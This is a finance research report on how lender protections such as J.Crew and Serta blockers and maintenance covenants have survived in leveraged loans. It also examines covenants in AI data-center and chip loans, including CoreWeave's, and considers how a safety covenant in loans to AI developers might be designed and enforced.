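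A blocker can also fail because of its wording. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* describes a European loan from 2025 in which investors demanded a J.Crew blocker and got one that still permitted a drop-down. CreditSights' *The Bottom Line* suggests that some borrowers offer blockers because these satisfy lenders without reducing the borrower's flexibility much. Conway's figures fit this view. In the first half of 2026, when all the European deals had blockers, borrowers could add more debt and move more assets to unrestricted subsidiaries than in 2025.

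Many existing loans have no blocker. Miller (2026), in *Lens on Loopholes Q1'26 Update*, examined nearly all the loans in a major American index at the end of March. About 34% still had the gap that Serta used, and 31% had the J.Crew gap. The results varied widely by sponsor. The Serta gap appeared in 28 of 31 loans to companies owned by Blackstone, but in only 5 of 28 loans to companies owned by Clearlake.

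Bargaining power may help explain Blackstone's terms, but it can't fully explain why sponsors' terms differ, because Apollo is also one of the largest sponsors and only 7 of its 27 loans had the Serta gap. Lenders might insist on blockers more firmly when they distrust a sponsor, or some sponsors might care less about keeping the gap.

Feng (2025) argues in *Serta Blockers in US Leveraged Loans* that Serta blockers can make uptiers less likely. Uptiers were still common in 2025, but many of the companies that did them probably borrowed before blockers became standard. A fair test would compare distressed companies with and without a blocker.

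### Investors push back in 2026

Investors can also win better terms while a loan is still being marketed. Octus' *US Leveraged Loans Pushback Debut Tracker* (2026) found changes to material covenant terms in 59% of the American deals it tracked in the first half of 2026. The share rose from 54% in the first quarter to 63% in the second, and it was 83% for buyouts.

The most common change was a tighter ratio test for adding debt, in 25% of deals. Investors got tighter ratio tests for dividends and investments in 21% of deals, and added or strengthened at least one protection against liability management transactions in 33%. Octus does not list a new maintenance covenant among the main concessions.

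According to Miller, all eight loans that Covenant Review scored in March 2026 had at least one term tightened during their sale, compared with 39% in February. The share had last reached 100% in September 2022. The chemicals company Arclin made some of the biggest concessions, adding protections against the Serta, PetSmart and J.Crew maneuvers.

The market had turned against borrowers. The average yield premium on new loans rated single-B, a common rating for leveraged borrowers, rose by almost a percentage point in March, to its highest level in two and a half years. For the first time in three years, more borrowers had to raise the yield they offered during the sale than were able to cut it, and investors were withdrawing money from loan funds.

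Yet the average contract was weaker in March than in February, even after the concessions. On Covenant Review's scale from 1 (most protective) to 5, the average rose from 3.66 to 3.84. Before the concessions, the March loans would have averaged roughly 4.0, compared with about 3.7 in February. Borrowers who expect pushback can start by asking for more than they need, so a count of concessions can overstate lenders' gains. Eight loans are also too few to establish a trend.

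European loans gave lenders somewhat more protection in March, but CreditSights' *European Loans March Wrap Up* notes that stronger companies still got better terms and that sponsors' earlier contracts generally kept terms loose. A weak market seems to help lenders most when borrowers have few other options.

### What the surviving protections have in common

Protections seem to last when lenders gain from them directly and are few enough to enforce them. New ones spread when lenders have just seen a loss that a simple clause would have prevented, and when money is scarce. The table compares these conditions with the pressures against each protection.

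| Protection | What helped it | What worked against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on the revolver | A few banks can enforce it | Banks compete for sponsors' deals | Survives with looser limits |
| Quarterly test in smaller private loans | Few lenders, and borrowers with few alternatives | Little so far | Survives |
| Quarterly test in larger American private loans | Few lenders | Borrowers can get covenant-lite loans elsewhere | Missing from almost half of one law firm's 2025 deals |
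| Quarterly test in syndicated term loans after 2008 | A weak market | Many lenders and costly negotiations | Returned briefly, then disappeared |
| Uptier blocker | A visible loss, model wording and little cost to a healthy borrower | Many lenders | Spread within two years |
| Ban on unrestricted subsidiaries | A visible loss | Borrowers have other uses for them | Did not spread |

The financial crisis is the hardest case for this pattern. Lenders had just suffered heavy losses, money was scarce, and the quarterly maintenance test was familiar. Maintenance covenants returned to new term loans in 2008 and 2009 but began to disappear again as soon as lending recovered.

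Berlin and colleagues think lenders learned from the crisis that covenants were a burden when a large group had to negotiate over them. They followed 112 companies that breached a covenant between 2006 and 2010. Among those whose loans included a portion designed for institutional investors, 8% later filed for bankruptcy, compared with 2% of the others. When lenders did agree to new terms, the interest spread rose by about 0.45 percentage points more on the institutional deals. The sample is small, and weaker companies may have been more likely to have such loans. Still, lenders who had been through these negotiations had a reason to let only the banks hold the covenant.

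A visible loss therefore helps a protection survive or return only if lenders blame the loss on the protection's absence. The lenders that Serta excluded could point to the sentences in their contract that had allowed the exclusion. Lenders to a failed covenant-lite borrower can't easily show that a quarterly covenant test would have saved them money, and researchers studying hundreds of defaults have also struggled to show this.

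Larger private credit deals are evidence against the idea that concentrated lenders keep their covenants, because many funds that could have enforced a quarterly test on their own gave it up anyway. The revolver covenants that Moody's studied are also weakening, although banks still hold most revolvers.

It is easy to find an explanation afterwards for each protection that survived, because there are few cases and many possible advantages. The most informative comparison is between uptier blockers and limits on unrestricted subsidiaries, because the same kinds of lenders and borrowers negotiated both in the same years. Lenders had seen losses from both uptiers and drop-downs, and had known about drop-downs for longer. Yet they quickly won uptier blockers, which hardly restrict a healthy borrower, and made little progress on unrestricted subsidiaries, where tighter limits would have restricted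 the borrower's ordinary business.

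## What protections do lenders to AI developers and data centers get today?

Lenders to AI data centers have often kept the kind of financial test that disappeared from leveraged loans. In many of these loans, as in project finance, a company set up for the purpose owns the building or the chips and repays its lenders from its customers' payments. Much less is public about what OpenAI and Anthropic promise lenders when they borrow in their own names.

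### Who owes the money

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, borrow heavily by selling bonds. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs estimates of $250 billion of hyperscaler debt in fiscal 2026 and $420 billion in 2027. The company itself owes this money, so bondholders rely on its whole business for repayment. These bonds are normally unsecured and have no maintenance covenants. The lack of these protections matters little while the company earns many times its interest bill, but if its finances weaken, bondholders can do little except sell.

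A hyperscaler can also rent a data center from a separate company that borrows to build it. Meta did this with Hyperion, a 4-million-square-foot complex in Louisiana. A joint venture builds and owns the complex and Meta rents it, which keeps the $26 billion of debt off Meta's balance sheet. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), lenders competed for the deal because Meta gave them a special guarantee.

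Data center loans combine the ongoing financial covenants that project finance lenders expect with the cash-flow sweeps common in real estate, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Suppose a data center has $130 million left after running costs and owes $100 million in debt payments. A full sweep would use the remaining $30 million to repay the loan early, though the owners might have preferred a dividend. Private credit funds typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks for construction loans.

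These lenders depend heavily on the tenant. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone, three large private credit managers, point to their tenants' multiyear contracts. Moody's is more concerned about construction setbacks and loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. A long lease is less reassuring if the building is finished late and the tenant can delay paying.

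The tenant's contract can also end long before the borrower's own obligations do. Volta Infra Holdings, a seven-month-old startup, agreed to provide Anthropic with computing power for six years, starting at a site in Norway. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sixteen-year lease on the site, so Volta could owe rent for about ten years after Anthropic's contract ends. Volta had raised $300 million and wanted to borrow $5 billion. *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup* (Park) reports that a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit from J.P. Morgan backs the $10 billion agreement with Anthropic. This is a bank's promise to pay up to that amount if a party to the contract does not, and it covers about an eighth of the deal.

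Loans secured on AI chips often go to a subsidiary that owns the chips and serves particular customers. The chips can lose value quickly as newer ones arrive, so lenders look for another source of repayment. In 2026, Apollo and Blackstone closed a $35 billion financing to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed their residual value to the senior lenders (The Cryptonomist, 2026). If Broadcom guaranteed that chips bought for $100 million would be worth $40 million on a certain date, and they sold for $15 million, it would pay the other $25 million.

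Lenders charge much more without that guarantee. According to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, the debt with Broadcom's backing yields 5.75%, while $4.5 billion of junior debt without it pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap comes to about $124 million a year on the junior debt. The extra yield compensates the junior lenders both for ranking last and for relying more on Anthropic.

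Reuters describes it as typical for chipmakers to back the senior debt that pays for an AI company's chips and to guarantee the rent on its data centers. A lender with such a guarantee has less reason to monitor the AI company closely. Similarly, Jang found that banks making ordinary corporate loans loosened their monitoring most when collateral would repay them in full.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own revolving credit lines. Anthropic got a five-year, $2.5 billion line in 2025, after OpenAI got one for $4 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations* reports that Anthropic was arranging billions of dollars more by July 2026. It was later close to expanding its line to $15 billion before its IPO, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in AInauten's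 *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*.

These reports give the size of the credit lines but not their covenants. Revolvers for heavily indebted companies nearly always have a financial covenant, so the developers' lines may have one too. For a fast-growing company without steady profits, a cash or revenue minimum would make more sense than a limit based on EBITDA. American companies that go public generally have to file their important contracts, so Anthropic's share sale should show whether these guesses are right. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has also sold bonds.

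| Kind of debt | Who owes the money | What lenders rely on | Covenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | The cloud company | Its whole business, usually without collateral | Normally no maintenance covenant |
| Data center loans | A company that owns or leases the site | The site, the tenant's contract and often a guarantee | Often financial tests and cash sweeps |
| Chip loans | Often a subsidiary that owns the chips | The chips, customer contracts and often a guarantee | Coverage tests in CoreWeave's loans |
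| Developers' credit lines | The developer | Its own finances | Not reported |

### Three tests in a CoreWeave loan

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, is the best public source of information on chip loans. It has been publicly traded since March 2025 and files its major loan contracts with the securities regulator, with some passages redacted.

In July 2025, a CoreWeave subsidiary signed a delayed draw term loan, which lets it borrow the money in stages, to pay for equipment that would serve OpenAI. The subsidiary's assets secure the loan. CoreWeave announced an interest rate 4 percentage points above the benchmark and a repayment date of August 21, 2030. Ten banks took part, led by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG.

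The contract contains three financial tests. The first, minimum liquidity, requires a certain amount of ready money to be available on each monthly payment date. This guards against a sudden cash shortage, but a borrower can have plenty of cash this month and still be unable to repay its debt over five years.

The debt service coverage ratio, the usual test in project finance, addresses that longer-term risk. CoreWeave's contract requires cash flow of at least 1.40 times the debt payments due over the latest three months. If those payments total $200 million, the borrower needs cash flow of $280 million. With $250 million, it could make every payment on time but would still be in breach, because its ratio would be 1.25.

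The third test, called the contract realization ratio, compares the money the borrower has billed or received under the OpenAI contract with the amount it projected. The minimum is 0.85. If the borrower projected $400 million over three months, billing $340 million is enough. If late equipment holds billing to $300 million, the ratio is 0.75. CoreWeave can raise it to the minimum by putting in $40 million of its own money, because the formula counts new equity as contract revenue.

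The formula matches three months of bills with the cash that the borrower projected for about a year later, on what is called a "net 360 basis". This suggests that OpenAI has roughly a year to pay each bill. If so, the realization test could detect a late data center as soon as the bills fell short, long before a test based on cash would. Both tests apply monthly once they start, more often than the quarterly tests in a covenant-heavy leveraged loan.

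### What lenders received for relaxing the tests

On December 31, 2025, all the lenders agreed to relax these terms. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) cut the liquidity minimum to $100 million for certain payment dates. The minimum then drops to $75 million in August 2027 and to $50 million a year later. For a borrower with $200 million of debt payments every three months, $100 million covers about six weeks of those payments.

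The amendment also postponed the first coverage test to October 31, 2027, which is 27 months after the subsidiary signed the loan and less than three years before the loan comes due. The realization test began earlier, in February 2026, but until October 28, 2026 CoreWeave could use new equity to pass it as often as it liked. Since then it has been able to do so in up to three of any four months.

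The published text mentions no fee and no increase in the interest rate, though lenders sometimes put fees in separate letters. It does require the borrower to give lenders information. Each month until May 2026, the borrower had to update a schedule attached to the contract and have an officer certify the update. It also had to try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm part of the update. Before each new draw on the loan, an officer must certify a matter connected with the latest changes to the OpenAI contract. CoreWeave has blacked out the details.

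The borrower now needs the lead banks' consent for any change that matters to lenders in the main contracts that produce its cash, and the banks can't withhold consent unreasonably. A lead bank loses this right if its share of the loan ever falls to half its original share or less. This rule keeps the decision with banks that still have a lot of money at stake, which was often not the case in leveraged loans. The consent right also gives the banks some influence over OpenAI's contract, although OpenAI is not the borrower.

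The construction reports suggest that lenders were mainly worried about late delivery. If so, the exchange was sensible. A coverage test that began before the equipment was earning money could have put a sound project into default, and the lenders would probably have had to waive the breach. Instead, they got earlier warning of further delays, but the loan's main test of whether the project can cover its debt payments will not apply for most of the loan's first half.

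CoreWeave and its lenders agreed to these changes before any default, since the amendment could take effect only if there was none. A group of banks this small can agree quickly. But when lenders postpone a test before it has ever applied, it gives them less protection than the original contract appeared to provide.

### CoreWeave's loans in 2026

In March 2026, another CoreWeave subsidiary arranged an $8.5 billion loan, the first investment-grade loan secured by AI chips and a customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion back the loan. Moody's rated it A3, well above CoreWeave's other chip loans that year.

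CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for this loan shows how much lenders were willing to rely on Meta. They charge 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark and accept a coverage ratio of 1.15. CoreWeave guarantees the debt only if it commits certain "bad acts", which in contracts like this usually means fraud or similar misconduct. If the subsidiary simply runs out of money, the lenders have its chips and contracts but no general claim on the parent.

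CoreWeave pays a much higher interest rate when it borrows on its own credit. In April, CoreWeave (2026) announced unsecured notes due in 2031 that pay 9.75%. The fixed-rate portion of the March loan pays about 2 percentage points more than US government bonds.

The $3.1 billion loan that followed in May was the first of its kind that banks syndicated publicly. Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that this brought in a wider range of investors and let them trade the loan afterwards. Moody's rated it Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, so it counts as a leveraged loan. Most leveraged loans sold this way are covenant-lite, but this one has a maintenance covenant. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the deal lists a minimum coverage ratio of 1.35 and a full guarantee from the parent.

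In August, CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan of about five years, backed by customer contracts that last three years on average. The contracts behind its earlier loans lasted until the debt was due. CoreWeave (2026) presented the change as a sign that lenders are confident its chips will keep their value. Lenders charged a percentage point more than in May but, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), kept the minimum coverage ratio at 1.35.

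| Loan | Main customers | Points above benchmark | Minimum coverage ratio | Coverage test starts by | Parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | 4.00 | 1.40 | October 2027, after the amendment | Yes |
| March 2026, $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 | 1.15 | July 2027 | Only for "bad acts" |
| May 2026, $3.1 billion | Several | 4.50 | 1.35 | October 2026 | Yes |
| August 2026, $2.6 billion | Several, on shorter contracts | 5.50 | 1.35 | Around the end of 2026 | Yes |

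The riskier CoreWeave loans have stricter tests. Among leveraged loans, by contrast, covenant-lite terms were most common for the most indebted companies. One explanation is that lenders to a single project have nothing else to fall back on if its cash flow fails, so they care more about measuring that cash flow. Chip loans are also new, so investors have no record of defaults to judge them by.

The May loan has maintenance covenants even though it was sold to many investors, contrary to the usual expectation. But it involves only one borrower, and as the first publicly sold loan of its type, it may have needed stronger terms to attract buyers. Covenant-lite lending also took years to spread, so later loans of this type may still drop these covenants.

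The August loan weakened lenders' protection in a different way, by outlasting the average customer contract. If CoreWeave repaid the $2.6 billion in five equal yearly installments, it would still owe about $1 billion after three years, when the average contract would have ended. It could renew contracts or find new customers, but nobody knows what three-year-old chips will earn in 2029. One extra percentage point of interest over the five years comes to $78 million, or 7.5% of that $1 billion. If the loan is otherwise as risky as the one in May, the extra interest leaves lenders better off only if they expect to lose less than 7.5% of the balance not covered by contracts.

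The coverage test would detect a drop in income after the contracts end, but by then the lenders' bargaining power would come mainly from CoreWeave's guarantee and a claim to old chips. Lenders kept the covenant but accepted a weaker source of repayment, and counting covenants would not show that change.

### Is the market still crowded?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI borrowers had little trouble finding lenders. CoreWeave's March loan was "meaningfully oversubscribed", according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the lead banks, and CoreWeave used the same words about its August loan. Oversubscription means investors offered to lend more than the borrower wanted at the final price. It doesn't prove they would have accepted worse terms, and in August they got a higher rate than in May.

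By September, some borrowers were finding it harder to raise money. CleanSpark, a data center developer building for Meta, had to make big concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Lenders had competed to finance a Meta project a year earlier, but that project came with Meta's own guarantee.

In September, Oracle unsettled investors who had lent against its leases by sending a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a planned data center in New Mexico. Oracle's agreement to rent the site had helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks. A state official had rejected part of the plans during the summer, and the notice reserved a right to delay payments because of events outside Oracle's control. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, stresses that the notice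 did not cancel the lease and that Oracle said the project was on schedule.

Spreads on debt for other data centers with Oracle as a tenant jumped that morning, then partly recovered by the end of the day. Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Prices of very long bonds move a lot when yields change, so a price that low didn't necessarily mean Oracle was near default. A 6% bond due in 2055 would fall to roughly 77 cents if investors started to demand a yield of about 8%, even if they all expected full repayment.

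The dispute also showed that lenders to the same project can have opposing interests. Oracle's bondholders are better off if Oracle can avoid paying for a building that isn't ready, but the banks that lent to the developer need those payments.

The pullback spread in early November after a sharp fall in technology shares. Reuters reported on November 9 that some banks had within days become reluctant to finance more AI deals, even those backed by Anthropic or Google. Spreads on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had widened by about half a percentage point since the start of the year, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies outside AI. Bonds from Meta and SpaceX were trading below face value.

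Some lenders had little capacity left for more data center debt. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centers had grown in three years from 8% to 12% of its commercial real estate lending, and stood at $29 billion. The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere* describes how credit analysts now separate AI-linked debt from other debt. This makes it easier for a lender to see how much it holds and set a limit.

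This differs from the years when covenant-lite lending became standard, because loan funds then had more cash than deals. Goldman forecasts that hyperscalers alone will borrow over 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. If lenders don't raise their limits to match, AI borrowers will have to compete for loans.

Many AI companies also depend on one another for money and business, a pattern Peck calls circular financing. Guarantees from chipmakers are one example. Broadcom would have to pay the most if AI chips suddenly lost value, which would probably happen when falling demand for AI was also hurting its own sales.

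Borrowers with strong deals could still raise money. On November 30, Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) relayed a report that CoreWeave was marketing a new loan at 3.25 points above the benchmark. That is a point more than it paid on the Meta-backed loan in March, or an extra $43 million a year in interest. The two loans may differ in other ways, but lenders seem to be still willing to rely on Meta at a higher rate. By the end of 2026, the market was therefore less crowded, especially for weaker borrowers, but still open.

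### What lenders asked for when they could

The clearest change in the autumn was higher spreads. They are also the easiest change to see, because borrowers announce interest rates but often keep the rest of the contract private. For example, CleanSpark (2026) announced $2.276 billion of secured notes from a wholly owned subsidiary, but the published reports of its concessions don't establish whether investors won stronger covenants or just more money.

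Besides paying a high rate, Volta accepted a provision tied to credit ratings on its $5 billion of debt, as DiMauro and Hoffman reported in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check on the AI-financing boom* (2026). Such clauses commonly raise the interest rate, or give lenders other rights, if a rating falls or the borrower fails to get one. In effect, they let lenders rely on a ratings agency to monitor the company. Problems that a coverage test would miss can trigger a rating clause, though how soon depends on how quickly the agency acts.

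Collateral also became more important. According to Reuters, Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing power, considered selling high-yield bonds in September but dropped the idea in October. That month it arranged a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead. High-yield bonds rarely have maintenance covenants, and many are unsecured, so the lender is probably in a stronger position than bondholders would have been. Whether the loan includes a financial test is not public.

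Lenders were also reading customer contracts more carefully. Reuters reports that they checked operating deadlines, service obligations and the conditions under which large technology companies could reduce or end their commitments. They tested whether the cash flow would survive a recession. This scrutiny doesn't itself change loan terms, but it could lead to terms that protect lenders better. After Oracle's notice, a lender would have good reason to ask for a lease that excuses late payment in fewer cases, or for a guarantee that applies during delays.

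CoreWeave's March and May loans already give lenders some protection if a customer contract fails. Certain adverse events affecting important contracts count as events of default, so if a customer abandoned its contract, lenders might be able to act before the coverage ratio fell.

All these terms help lenders get repaid, so it makes sense that lenders used their bargaining power to get them. The December 2025 amendment fits the same pattern because lenders made a concession on the timing of a financial test and gained control over the revenue contract and information about construction.

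### An export clause, but no disclosed safety covenant

The disclosed terms of these deals do not address AI safety. They do not require borrowers to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, or report safety incidents to lenders. A safety covenant could exist in an unpublished contract or in CoreWeave's redacted passages, but there is no sign of one. A serious accident might trigger a default if it caused a customer to cancel an important contract, but lenders would gain rights only after the harm was done.

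The closest reported term to a safety covenant concerns export controls. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a possible loan to Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the private equity firm Bain Capital. The loan could grow to $6.6 billion. Citigroup and JPMorgan added wording that makes the borrower responsible for following American chip rules, including the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies, and lets the banks call a default if they find a breach. This is more specific than the usual promise to obey sanctions, although the documents could still change.

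The banks had particular reason to worry because Bridge used to sell computing power in Malaysia to Megaspeed, which the United States is investigating over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bridge has replaced it with another customer. Washington had also just issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

This clause resembles a safety covenant because it concerns how the borrower lets others use its computing power and gives lenders a right to act before any payment is missed. But an existing law defines the forbidden conduct, and a bank that financed a violation could face trouble with its own government. No comparable rule holds lenders responsible for a developer's safety practices.

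Lenders with less exposure to American law didn't copy the clause. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had left their terms unchanged, and said American banks had more to lose if something went wrong.

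## What would a safety covenant in an AI loan require, and of whom?

No public AI loan appears to contain a safety covenant, which would require the borrower to keep up stated AI safety practices and give lenders rights if it did not. Such a covenant is most likely to appear in loans to companies that develop AI, and two of these loan contracts became public in 2026.

xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed a $20 billion bridge loan in March. The covenant headings in its *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026) cover inspections, sanctions, bribery and a single financial test, among other things, but none refers to AI. Anthropic filed a credit agreement with its IPO documents on October 26, and no safety covenant in it has come to light. Large parts of Anthropic's commercial contracts are blacked out. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that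 a company may omit only what it treats as confidential and immaterial. A right to call a default over a safety failure would be hard to describe as immaterial.

Ordinary loan terms may already require some safety measures. SpaceX's loan, like most, has a covenant requiring the borrower to comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and limit them. A developer that ignored its own framework could therefore breach both the law and its loan contract. But these covenants usually excuse violations that don't threaten the borrower's finances, and they don't require the developer to show lenders any evidence.

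### Three possible designs

The mildest covenant would require the developer to tell lenders about any serious safety incident within five business days. The developer would also have to send them the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An incident would not itself be a breach, because treating it as one would give the developer a reason to hide it. The contract could borrow its definition of an incident from California's SB 53. That law already requires developers to describe how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

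The law firm Goulston & Storrs has proposed something close to a safety covenant. Its article *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, March 2026) suggests that lenders to companies that depend on AI consider asking for reports of regulatory inquiries, material model failures, significant data incidents and AI-related lawsuits. These reports would reach lenders only after something had gone wrong, whereas evaluation results could warn them earlier.

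Sending those results to a large group of lenders would be unwise because the details might help an attacker. Lenders who receive unpublished information may also be unable to trade the loan. An outside expert could read the full results and send lenders a summary. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for its $3.1 billion loan in May already provides for an "Approved Technical Advisor", whose name CoreWeave has blacked out. It also attaches standard forms for operating and construction reports.

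Even ordinary disclosure can be hard to get from a sought-after borrower. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that a lack of detailed financial figures led some lenders to turn down Anthropic-linked notes that Broadcom did not back, though others bought them. Anthropic had just filed confidentially for its IPO, which may explain its reluctance to share the figures.

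A stricter design is a maintenance test. The developer would promise to keep a published safety framework in force, follow it, and give lenders an outside auditor's report on its compliance by a fixed date each year. This audit duty would go beyond SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

Under an incurrence test, the developer could not borrow to train a model larger than any it had trained before until it had completed the evaluations listed in the covenant. Because the new model would not exist yet, the developer would have to run them on its most capable existing model.

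This resembles the "if-then commitments" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, under which a developer takes specific precautions once a model reaches a set level of capability. A developer that never looks for a dangerous capability won't find one, so the precautions are never triggered. The covenant would partly fix this by requiring the developer to look before it could borrow.

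The table sets out possible terms for each design. The periods are illustrative.

| | Duty to report | Maintenance test | Incurrence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident or a finished evaluation | The same date every year | New borrowing to train a larger model |
| Evidence | A signed notice, with details for an outside expert | The published framework and an outside auditor's report | Results of the listed evaluations, confirmed by an outside expert |
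| Time to cure | 10 business days to send a missing report | 90 days to fix the fault and have the auditor check again | 30 days to repay money borrowed too early |
| Lenders' right on breach | Refuse further lending until the report arrives | Charge more interest, then call a default if the fault remains | Call a default if the developer does not repay |

Higher interest alone would probably not change a large developer's behavior. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). One extra percentage point on a fully drawn $15 billion credit line would cost $150 million a year, about 0.3% of that revenue. Calling a default would be a much stronger threat, but lenders rarely want to do it.

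The incurrence test also would not apply if a developer trained a larger model without borrowing. The developer could use its revenue, sell shares or lease chips that another company has borrowed to buy. The contract would have to count such leases as borrowing. It would also need a measure of a model's size, probably the computing power used in training, but a developer might build a more dangerous model without using more computing power.

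### Most of the debt belongs to someone else

All three designs assume that the developer is the borrower, but often another company is. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance chips and data centers for Anthropic, and other companies owe all of it. The table compares that debt with two arrangements in which Anthropic is the borrower: the credit line it was arranging before its IPO, and the Broadcom notes that Rijo describes.

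| Debt | Borrower | Source of repayment | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion for chips | AI XPV Platform, which owns the chips | Anthropic's payments under a five-year lease | Broadcom, for $30 billion of the debt |
| $15.2 billion for data centers | Five project companies | Rent from Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic | Google, for part of the risk |
| Credit line of up to $15 billion | Anthropic | Anthropic's own funds | None reported |
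| Up to $42 billion of notes sold to Broadcom | Anthropic | Anthropic's own funds | None reported |

AI XPV Platform exists to own chips and lease them out. It trains no models and has no safety framework, so a safety covenant in its loan would require it to promise something only Anthropic can do. The same is true of the companies that own the data centers. The duty would have to bind the developer through another contract.

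The simplest route would be for Anthropic to guarantee the chip company's debt and make its safety promises in the guarantee. The loan could then treat a broken promise as a default. But in these deals the outside support comes from Broadcom and Google, which can promise to pay but not that Anthropic will run its evaluations. Anthropic would also have little reason to guarantee the debt, because leasing the chips spares it from owing the full purchase price.

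Anthropic could instead make its safety promises in the lease it signs with the chip company. The loan would then require the chip company to keep those clauses in the lease and enforce them. Lenders such as CoreWeave's banks already have some control over contracts of this kind.

This route is most likely to fail at enforcement. Suppose the chip company owes its lenders $100 million, the remaining lease payments would cover the full debt, and the chips would sell for $60 million. If the company ended the lease over a failed safety audit, the lenders would lose $40 million, so they would almost certainly tell the company to overlook the breach. A clause that raised the rent after a breach would be more believable, because enforcing it would cost the lenders nothing.

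Broadcom's guarantee creates another difficulty. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold and cover the lenders' shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If a failed safety audit counted as a default, Broadcom could owe billions even though Anthropic had never missed a payment. Broadcom would probably insist on excluding safety breaches from its guarantee, and the lenders would then bear the cost of enforcement themselves.

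The chain is longer for data centers. At Lake Mariner in New York, project companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion and will rent the buildings to Fluidstack for an initial ten years. Fluidstack supplies the capacity to Anthropic. A safety duty would need matching clauses in the loan, Fluidstack's lease and Anthropic's customer contract. The project companies and Fluidstack would have to be willing to enforce it against the customer whose payments they depend on.

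Even if they were, the duty might cover only what happened in that building, and the developer could train the model somewhere else. To prevent this, the customer contract would have to cover everything the developer does, which is a lot for one landlord to ask. The export clause that American banks wanted in the Bridge Data Centres loan is easier to pass through a landlord, because a landlord can find out who its tenant is and refuse a forbidden one. It can't easily tell whether the tenant has tested a model properly.

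The developer's own credit line therefore looks like the best place for a safety covenant. But if Anthropic hasn't drawn on the line, its banks have no loan to call in and can only refuse to lend. The Broadcom notes give the lender a more direct claim and already include a penalty rate. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. Broadcom is unlikely to enforce a safety covenant, though, because it earns more when Anthropic uses more chips.

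### Deciding whether the developer has complied

Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025) describes financial covenants as an "objective and measurable framework" for monitoring a borrower. A sample clause in the full article caps total borrowings at a set percentage of net worth. If a company has borrowed $400 million and has a net worth of $1 billion, its ratio is 40%, and anyone with the audited accounts can check it.

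Financial tests also involve judgment, both about what counts as EBITDA and about what assets are worth. An AI company's net worth depends heavily on the value of its software and intellectual property, so Sidley advises lenders to value them conservatively and often. But a formula in the contract settles most of these questions in advance, and an auditor checks the inputs.

Safety frameworks leave much more to judgment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes the weapons-risk threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which a model crossed if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Competent evaluators could disagree about what counts as significant help. xAI and Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to audit,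 but a model can score below the limit and still be dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't measure.

The developer also writes the framework and can revise it. All twelve policies that METR compared allowed for updates. A promise to follow "the published framework" is a bit like a leverage covenant whose limit the borrower can raise from 6.5 to 8 times EBITDA whenever it likes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

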